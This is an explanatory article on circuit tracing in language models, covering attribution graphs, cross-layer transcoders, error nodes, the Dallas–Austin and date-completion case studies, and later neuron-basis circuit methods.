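# Circuit tracing in language models and the selection of causal features by hand or by machine

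## What circuit tracing tries to explain

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a neural network as well as its inputs and outputs. The method produces a graph whose nodes stand for words of the prompt, patterns the model detected while processing it, and possible next words. The arrows show how strongly each node raised or lowered another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

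A program computes the graph, but in those two papers people decided what the nodes meant, which ones to group together and which to leave out of the final picture. Several groups have since tried to automate those decisions.

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with a simple example. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model added "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. The answer would be the same either way, so it can't show which process produced it. Inside the model, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of an intermediate "Texas" step, with a more direct shortcut running alongside it.

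### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and it produces one new token at a time. It first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the model's size. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Circuit tracing depends on this additivity, because it lets researchers split the vector into its terms and work out how much each one contributed.

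A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions. In the Dallas prompt, information about Dallas has to reach the last word, "is", where the model produces its answer. Attention does this through several heads working in parallel, each of which copies part of the vector at one position to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies. Circuit tracing uses this separation to explain only what each head copies, taking as given where it copies from.

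The second part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activations of a large set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each activation (in the original design, one that sets negative values to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities. Explaining why Haiku wrote "Austin" therefore means explaining why the logit for "Austin" was so high.

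### Why neurons make poor building blocks

Listing the neurons that contributed to a logit does little to explain it, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron fires on both Texas and cooking instructions, we learn little about what the model was computing from the fact that it fired.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. It can do so by giving each concept a direction. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. When a model uses these directions, a single neuron responds a little to many concepts. In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still list superposition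 as a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every concept.

If concepts are directions, researchers can try to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of entries from a very large dictionary. Its training objective penalises both reconstruction error and activity in the dictionary, so that only a few entries are active at once. Each entry is called a feature and ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that crowdworkers rated features from the small model Pythia-70M as significantly easier to interpret than its neurons.

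Sparse autoencoders describe the vector at one place in the model, but not how an MLP turns one vector into another. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to follow a computation through the layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each autoencoder feature is a mixture of many neurons, so tracing one feature to another across an MLP means accounting for all of those neurons and their nonlinearities. A researcher can still measure the connection on one input, but the measurement may not hold for others. For example, if a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one sentence, the measurement does not show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always would.

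Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input with few active features. The connection between two features therefore no longer runs through the original neurons. For features at the same token position, the direct connection splits into a fixed part, which comes from the trained weights, and the earlier feature's activation on the current prompt. Transcoder features seemed no less interpretable than autoencoder features. In a blind inspection of 50 random features of each kind, the researchers judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. The sample is small, so it rules out little more than a large loss of interpretability.

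### Circuits, interventions and attribution

A circuit is a part of the model's computation, drawn as a graph, that accounts for some behaviour. The nodes may be attention heads, whole MLPs, neurons or features, and the edges show how information flows between them. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single query from circuits for a task, which researchers average over a dataset of similar prompts. Most work before 2025 was on task circuits, while circuit tracing is used to look for single-query circuits.

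To decide whether a node belongs in a circuit, researchers need to know how much it matters. One of the two ways to find out is to change the node and see what happens. Marks and colleagues illustrate this kind of intervention with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", and with a measure *m* of how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. They run the model on the first input but replace one neuron's activation *a* with the value *a′* that it takes on the second. The resulting change in *m* is that neuron's effect. This technique, called activation patching, gives direct causal evidence but requires a new run of the model for every node or edge tested.

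Attribution estimates the same quantity without making the change. It takes the gradient of *m*, meaning the rate at which *m* would respond to a tiny change in *a*, and multiplies it by the size of the full change:

m(with a set to a′) − m(unchanged) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

One backward pass through a model gives the gradients for all its nodes and edges. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) could therefore score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass.

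The estimate can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared it with real interventions on a task of completing Python documentation and found a weak match (R² = 0.27), with attribution overstating the effects roughly twofold. When they moved the worst-estimated edges gradually from one value to the other, the effect levelled off along the way, so the slope at the starting point overestimated the effect of the full change. Marks and colleagues found the estimate mostly accurate for autoencoder features. It understated effects in the earliest parts of the model, and they switched to a slower version that takes the gradient at ten points between the two values.

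Circuit tracing uses attribution to draw arrows between features and intervention to check them. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with transcoder features and held attention fixed. This makes the direct effect of one feature on the input to another exactly linear, so the gradient measures it exactly instead of approximating it. However, the replacement model may reach the same outputs as the original by different means, so the arrows may not describe how the original works.

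### From circuits found by hand to attribution graphs

Finding the first substantial circuits in language models took a lot of manual work. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, picks the right name to end a sentence. If John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands some milk to somebody, the model should pick "John". Their explanation involved 26 attention heads, which they sorted into 7 classes by function.

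Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identified a common routine behind results like this. Researchers chose a behaviour, with a dataset and a measure for it, decided how finely to divide the model, and then patched one component after another to see which they could discard. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards, deleting each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model has to continue with a number above 17, it kept 68 of some 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

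Syed and colleagues then replaced the patching with attribution. Despite its rough estimates, their method recovered the known circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. In both papers, people had found the known circuits, and Syed and colleagues concede that such circuits are imperfect, so they are an unreliable standard for comparing methods.

These programs returned a list of important heads and MLPs, and researchers had to work out what each one did. Features were expected to make that easier. Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features and found that fewer than 100 of them accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But people still had to interpret the features. For one case study, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to keep the annotation manageable, which left 86 nodes,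 and the resulting circuit recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance.

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoders to circuit tracing. Their procedure starts from one feature, finds the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeats the search from each of those, dropping weaker candidates at each step. Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of this procedure and extended it to transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. They called the result an attribution graph.

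### The workflow in six steps

Applied to the Dallas prompt as Anthropic's researchers worked in 2025, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute. A program runs the prompt and works out the direct effect of each active feature on every later one, drawing on a dictionary of 30 million features. It adds error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. This step is automatic.
2. Prune. The program ranks nodes and edges by their influence on the output and removes the weakest. This too is automatic once someone has set the threshold, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.
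3. Label. A researcher looks at text on which a feature is active, and at the tokens it promotes, and gives it a name such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.
4. Group. The researcher gathers features that play a similar role on this prompt into a supernode, so that various features related to Texas become a single box. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms for this and found none that could produce all the groupings they needed.
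5. Simplify. The researcher picks the supernodes and arrows that go into the final diagram. In the Dallas diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and the two routes meet at "say Austin". Parts that are necessary but "boring", in Ameisen and colleagues' word, may stay out.
6. Test. The researcher chooses a supernode, suppresses it in the original model and compares the result with what the graph predicts. A computer runs the experiment, but a person designs it.

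Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before running the tests, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced completions that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, took the "California" features from that graph, and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain as recall of a memorised sentence about Dallas, though a shortcut could also contribute.

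The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from that quarter. Each graph took a long time to read, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the grouping in particular as labour-intensive. By August 2026, a language model could do the grouping and name the groups, in a pipeline that *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes.

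## How an attribution graph is computed

Researchers compute attribution graphs in two stages. They first train a transcoder on the model, which they need to do only once. A program then uses the transcoder to trace any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues developed both stages on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18L, a small 18-layer research model.

### Training the cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder replaces a single MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a model adds the same information to the stream at several layers, a CLT can represent this with one feature, while per-layer transcoders would need several.

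Let xₗ be the residual stream vector at layer l, at one token position. The CLT turns it into feature activations:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

Each row of the encoder matrix Eₗ corresponds to one feature. The dot product of that row with xₗ is the feature's preactivation, which is large when xₗ has a large component in the feature's direction. JumpReLU sets every preactivation below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so most features stay inactive.

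The CLT then estimates the output of the MLP at layer l by adding up what all the active features at that layer and earlier ones write to it:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here D₂ₗ is the decoder matrix from layer 2 to layer l, with one column for each layer-2 feature. Each feature has one encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

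Training adjusts these matrices to minimise the sum of two losses. The first measures how far the estimates are from the true MLP outputs yₗ:

reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

The second penalises activity:

sparsity loss = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₗᵢ‖ · aₗᵢ)

In this formula aₗᵢ is the activation of feature i at layer l, dₗᵢ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers set. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty whether its activation is moderate or very large. This makes the penalty roughly a count of active features. The formula includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking all the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

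Reducing one loss tends to increase the other, and λ sets the balance between them. Ameisen and colleagues aimed to keep the number of active features per token in the low hundreds, because early trials suggested that this gave readable graphs. A human judgement about readability therefore influences the graph before it is computed. Their largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The 30-million-feature CLT for Haiku averaged 235.

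### From a replacement model to a local one

Researchers can use a trained CLT to run the model with the estimates ŷₗ in place of the real MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. Its attention layers work as usual, but errors can build up across layers. An error at an early layer changes the vectors that later layers receive, and the CLT was trained only on activations from the original model, not on these altered vectors.

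The replacement model is therefore too inaccurate to explain a particular output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more accurate version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the error yₗ − ŷₗ at every layer and token position, and add these errors back in as constants. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their values from that run. The attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each head copies from each position. Before each attention layer and MLP, a transformer divides each vector by a measure of its size, called the normalisation denominator.

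After these changes the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly, though only on this one prompt.

Fixing the patterns and denominators also makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Suppose the activation of a feature on the word "Dallas" doubles. In the original model, this could change how strongly a head attends to "Dallas". It could also make the vector longer and so increase the denominator, which would shrink everything else in the vector. The effect on a later feature might then grow by much more or much less than a factor of two. In the local replacement model, a head multiplies the vector at "Dallas" by a fixed weight and a fixed matrix, and the denominator stays the same, so the direct effect doubles too. The nonlinearity of the MLPs is also avoided, because the features add their contributions directly to the stream. Each feature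 still has a threshold, so its preactivation is linear in the activations of earlier features, but its activation is linear only above the threshold.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- A token node stands for the embedding of one token of the prompt, the vector the model starts from at that position.
- A feature node stands for one active feature at one position. A feature that is active on two tokens gets two nodes.
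- An error node stands for the part of the MLP output at one layer and position that the CLT did not reproduce.
- An output node stands for the logit of a possible next token.

Most tokens in the vocabulary have almost no chance of coming next, so the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes output nodes only for the most likely ones. It selects the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

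Edges run from earlier nodes to feature and output nodes. Token nodes have no incoming edges because the computation starts there. Error nodes have none because nobody knows what the missing part of the output consists of, so a path traced back to an error node ends there.

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source on this prompt and wₛₜ is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's preactivation rises for each unit of the source's activation. It is "virtual" because the model doesn't store it anywhere. It follows from multiplying out the matrices that lie between the two features.

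A source's output can reach the target by many routes. It can stay in the residual stream at its own position and arrive unchanged apart from the fixed scaling. It can also pass through one or more attention heads, each of which multiplies it by a fixed attention weight and that head's own matrix. The virtual weight is the sum of the contributions from all these routes, for every layer before the target's that the source writes to. Without attention, and ignoring the scaling, it is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for those layers.

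Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the different routes with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital" are active at that word's position and have edges to features at the end of the prompt that promote an answer with "D" in the right place. These edges run through attention, because only attention moves information between positions. The "D" features have edges to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. The "Digital" features also have direct edges to the output node, which represent effects that reach it through attention without passing through any other feature.

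A small invented example shows the arithmetic. A source feature with activation 2 writes to two layers that come before the target's. The dot products of its two decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector are 0.5 and 0.25, so the virtual weight is 0.75 and the edge is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The target has two other inputs. A second feature suppresses it, with an edge of −0.4, and an error node contributes 0.3. The target's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges:

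1.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4

If the threshold is below 1.4, the target has an activation of 1.4, and the three edges account for all of it. They also imply that removing the first source would lower the preactivation to −0.1 and switch the target off.

### One backward pass for each target

A single backward pass computes all the edges into one target. This is faster than computing each edge separately, since even a short prompt can produce millions of them.

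The program puts the target's encoder vector into the residual stream at the point where the target reads from the stream, then runs a backward pass from there. The vector passes back down the stream and through the attention heads, whose patterns are held fixed. The program blocks the gradient at the MLP outputs and at the features. If the gradient continued through an intermediate feature, the result would mix a source's direct effect with effects that run through other nodes, which the graph represents with separate edges.

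The backward pass produces a gradient vector at every earlier layer and position, which shows how strongly the target would respond to anything written there. The program computes an edge's weight by taking the dot product of this gradient with the vector the source node wrote. For a token node, that vector is the embedding, and for an error node, it is the recorded error. For a feature, it is the activation multiplied by the decoder vector, and the program sums the dot products over the layers the feature writes to.

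Output nodes work the same way, except that the vector the model uses to compute the token's logit replaces the encoder vector. The program first subtracts the average of these vectors over the vocabulary (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). This removes from the edges any effect that raises every logit by the same amount, because such an effect would leave the probabilities unchanged.

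The program repeats the pass for each target, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. At 88 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 1,760 feature nodes and needs about as many passes, which a computer can run in batches. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues save time by starting at the outputs and continuing from the features that seem most influential so far. Hanna and Ameisen stopped at 7,500 feature nodes. Computing a graph took them a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

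### How much of the computation the features capture

Running the replacement model without error correction is the harshest test of a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues compared its most likely next token with the original model's on varied text from a public dataset. To exclude trivial predictions, they used only cases where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. With the largest 18L transcoder, the two models' top predictions matched in about half of these cases.

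They also measured the reconstruction error directly, and it averaged about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku. The researchers most wanted a good reconstruction of Haiku, since it is the more interesting model and the subject of the published case studies, but its error was nearly twice as large.

Two further scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input, ignoring signs, that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. In the invented example above, the target receives 1.5 and 0.4 from features and 0.3 from an error node, so its share is 1.9 out of 2.2, or 86%. The replacement score is a stricter measure, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node. If each step on a three-step path had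 an 86% share, only about 64% of the influence would reach the tokens (0.86³).

Ameisen and colleagues used their 10-million-feature CLT to compute a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". Before they removed any nodes, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. So features supplied most of the input to the important nodes, but nearly two fifths of the influence on the answer came from errors that nobody could interpret.

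Some graphs are much worse, such as the one Ameisen and colleagues computed for a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the features related to refusal. The CLT probably did so badly because text like this is rare in training data. Ordinary prompts can have this problem too. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reported that error nodes often block researchers from tracing the important circuits.

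These measures don't always improve together. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score got slightly worse, dropping from 0.723 to 0.705. They suspect that a different balance between the two training goals might have done better. The result is still a reason not to judge a transcoder by its next-token agreement alone.

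### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model matches the original perfectly on its prompt because the error terms guarantee it, so the match isn't strong evidence that the graph is right. A transcoder with completely random features would also match. Its estimates would be useless, but the recorded errors would make up the whole difference, and the logits would still be exactly right. The scores above would reveal such a transcoder immediately.

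Even a transcoder with no errors could be misleading. Adding a number to itself and multiplying it by itself both turn 2 into 4, so that case alone can't show which rule was used. With 3 as the input, the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 9. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point about CLTs. A CLT that reproduced every activation in its training data might still have learned a different function from the original model, and the difference would show only on other kinds of input. They hope that training on varied text, and on the output of every layer instead of just the final answer, makes this less likely, but they don't claim that such training rules it out.

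Addition may be a real case in which the transcoder gives the right answer on every sum but represents a smooth geometric method as a collection of separate cases. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition don't recover this structure. They contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one that responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier been less concerned, regarding their features as showing high- and low-precision versions of the same method. It is hard to say which description is right because both predict the same answers.

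To test whether the two models share a mechanism, one can change something inside both and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found reasonable agreement one layer after the change, but the agreement got considerably worse over the following layers.

### Training costs and open tools

Training the CLT takes much more compute than tracing. A feature at the first layer needs a decoder vector for every MLP in the model, so the number of decoder parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, measured in hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training.

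| Model | CLT features | Training tokens | Estimated H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

On a machine with eight H100s, that would take a little over a day for the smaller model and 20 days for the larger. These calculations assume the chips run at half their theoretical speed, and they leave out storage. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, saving the activations of every layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters takes over 130 terabytes for a billion tokens.

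In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B, using eight H100s for 17 hours (136 H100 hours). They used 300 million tokens and compressed the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 across this model and GPT-2. These scores are higher than in the "telephone" example, but the models and prompts are different, so the difference doesn't show that the newer transcoders are better.

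Most researchers can download transcoders that others have trained instead of training their own. Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library in May 2025. According to *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025), two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can make graphs without writing code. By August 2025, users had made more than 7,000 graphs there.

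The *circuit-tracer* library takes a model, a set of transcoders and a single prompt, and returns the graph. It also prunes and displays the graph, and lets users change the activation of any feature to see how the output changes. Transcoders are often much larger than the models they explain, so the library keeps the decoders on disk until it needs them. This lets it trace Gemma 2 2B on a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory, according to Hanna and colleagues. At the end of 2025 it handled models of up to 14 billion parameters. Version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

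Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. They found "Texas" features in the graph and "California" features in the graph for Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and boosted the "California" ones, the most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44% probability) to "Sacramento" (30%). The interventions were strong, multiplying the "Texas" activations by −4 and setting the "California" ones to ten times their original value. Still, the intermediate step that Anthropic found in its own model also seems to exist in Gemma, which anyone can download.

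### Goodfire's test on a known circuit

The Dallas experiment had no independent answer to check the graph against. The interpretability company Goodfire chose a task that has one, the same kind of date completion on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Researchers who worked out GPT-2 small's circuit for this task by hand in 2023 found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

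Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT with 589,824 features, of which 79 were active on an average token. The replacement model agreed with GPT-2 on 59% of tokens. The researchers wrote their own program to compute the graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and measured which answers each feature promoted.

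Many of the features were relevant and easy to interpret. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" tends to activate in text with many dates, just before the later years, and in one case before a date in Roman numerals. Goodfire obtained these results without the elaborate experiments of the 2023 study.

But the picture was less tidy than the one from 2023. That same feature promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it activated in phrases like "pros and cons", just before the second half of a contrasting pair.

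The mismatch may have several causes. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, and combining many prompts might have filtered out the irrelevant ones. It also measured each feature in isolation, although the features act together in the model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think some features are probably narrow because of how the transcoder was trained. The sparsity loss rewards explaining each input with as few active features as possible, and a feature that handles only the year 11 may do that better than a general one, even if GPT-2 itself uses the same neurons for every year.

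## Which units the graph is made of

A person or program selecting features from an attribution graph can choose only among those the graph contains. Training the transcoder determines the available features before anyone picks a prompt. This can go wrong, as it did with the narrow date features that Goodfire found, and Ameisen and colleagues met a similar problem in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, and larger CLTs tended to have narrower features. Anyone who wants a "say 'during'" step in the diagram therefore has to combine several features, and may need different ones for the next prompt.

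The graph also omits features that stay inactive on a prompt, even when their inactivity is part of the explanation. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. This is partly why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the standard graph has no node for the suppressed features.

### One transcoder for all layers or one for each

The nearest alternative to a CLT is a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the correct completion is "Denmark". The per-layer transcoder graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replaced the whole path.

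Average path length measures this difference. It is the number of edges between the prompt's tokens and the output, with more weight on paths that carry more influence. Ameisen and colleagues published these examples for 18L, with 10 million features of each kind:

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, capital-city prompt | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score, "telephone" prompt | 0.80 | 0.78 |
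| Replacement score, "telephone" prompt | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so a typical important node gets about the same share of its input from errors in both graphs. The replacement scores are far apart, probably because influence passes through more nodes in the per-layer graph and loses a share to errors at each one. A rough calculation fits this explanation. Losing 22% at each of 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph leaves 40% of the influence, while losing 20% at each of 2.3 steps in the other graph leaves 60%. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck.

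A CLT therefore saves the reader some work by merging Copenhagen nodes that they would otherwise group by hand. It also makes a trace less likely to break off. If a per-layer transcoder lacks the Copenhagen feature at just one layer, the path back to the prompt ends there in an error node.

But the merging can hide steps in the model's computation. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model does the same, the CLT graph has the right concepts but the wrong sequence of events, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it would then be unfaithful to the model. Because the merging happens during training, a reader can't undo it the way a person can separate seven nodes they grouped by hand.

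Researchers have also tried to improve CLTs without changing which layers their features write to. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed number of active features among the layers. At 360 active features per token, a flexible division scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a separate limit for each layer, averaged over 100 prompts. These gains are modest compared with the difference in the table, although the table shows only one prompt for each measure.

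### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers developed both kinds of transcoder because they thought neurons were too entangled to interpret. In 2026 several groups argued that this was wrong, or at least no longer true. A graph made of the model's own neurons needs no dictionary training and has no error nodes. It also has no substitute MLP that might reach the right output by a different mechanism from the model's.

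Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the subject-verb agreement test of Marks and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had treated each number in the MLP's output vector as a neuron, but the MLP's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together in that vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the second matrix, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They argue that the nonlinear function acts on each of these activations separately, which favors aligning useful information with individual neurons, and that nothing comparable happens to the output vector. The earlier choice of neurons may account for much of the advantage that features had over neurons in Pythia-70M.

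They also scored each neuron differently, replacing the ten-point version of attribution that Marks and colleagues had used with RelP. This method, derived from layer-wise relevance propagation, needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP computes the gradient in a linearised copy of the model. Like circuit tracing, it freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators, but it must also handle the MLP's nonlinearity, because no transcoder replaces the MLP.

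Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. One has passed through the function SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP holds σ(x) at its value on the prompt, which turns SiLU into multiplication by a constant. It also halves the gradient through each of the two numbers, because each would otherwise be credited with the whole product. The rest is ordinary attribution, with zero as the comparison value when there is no contrasting prompt.

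With these scores, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for the circuit. Setting all the other neurons to their average activations left the preference for the correct verb form almost intact, while setting just the 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better in circuits of the same size. However, the experiment did not include CLTs, and verb agreement is a simple behaviour.

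For the Dallas question, a harder test, the program found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score. The researchers picked 23 whose machine-written descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups similar to those in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in the expected way. In most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

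This is good evidence that some neurons have a recognisable role in a multi-step computation. It is weaker evidence about the other 234, because the researchers chose the 23 for being easy to understand. They had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. The number of edges is a bigger problem for a reader, since a circuit for the verb task needed about 100,000 to keep just over 80% of the preference. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and their follow-up system, ADAG, groups and describes the neurons automatically.

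### How many jobs a neuron has

Even a small circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its neurons do. An automated study by OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, reported a very different figure for the language model Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that Goodfire published in October 2026. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

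Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. As it developed, one neuron went from detecting the letters "iy" to detecting "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job with an offshoot. Someone else might count two, so the 90% figure depends partly on the same kind of judgement as grouping features by hand.

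In the more systematic companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many small MLPs ("experts") in each layer. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts on each forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also sorted each neuron's activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons had caused them and which later neurons used the result. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose causal effect far outweighed the rest. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which another model could use to predict when the neurons would fire.

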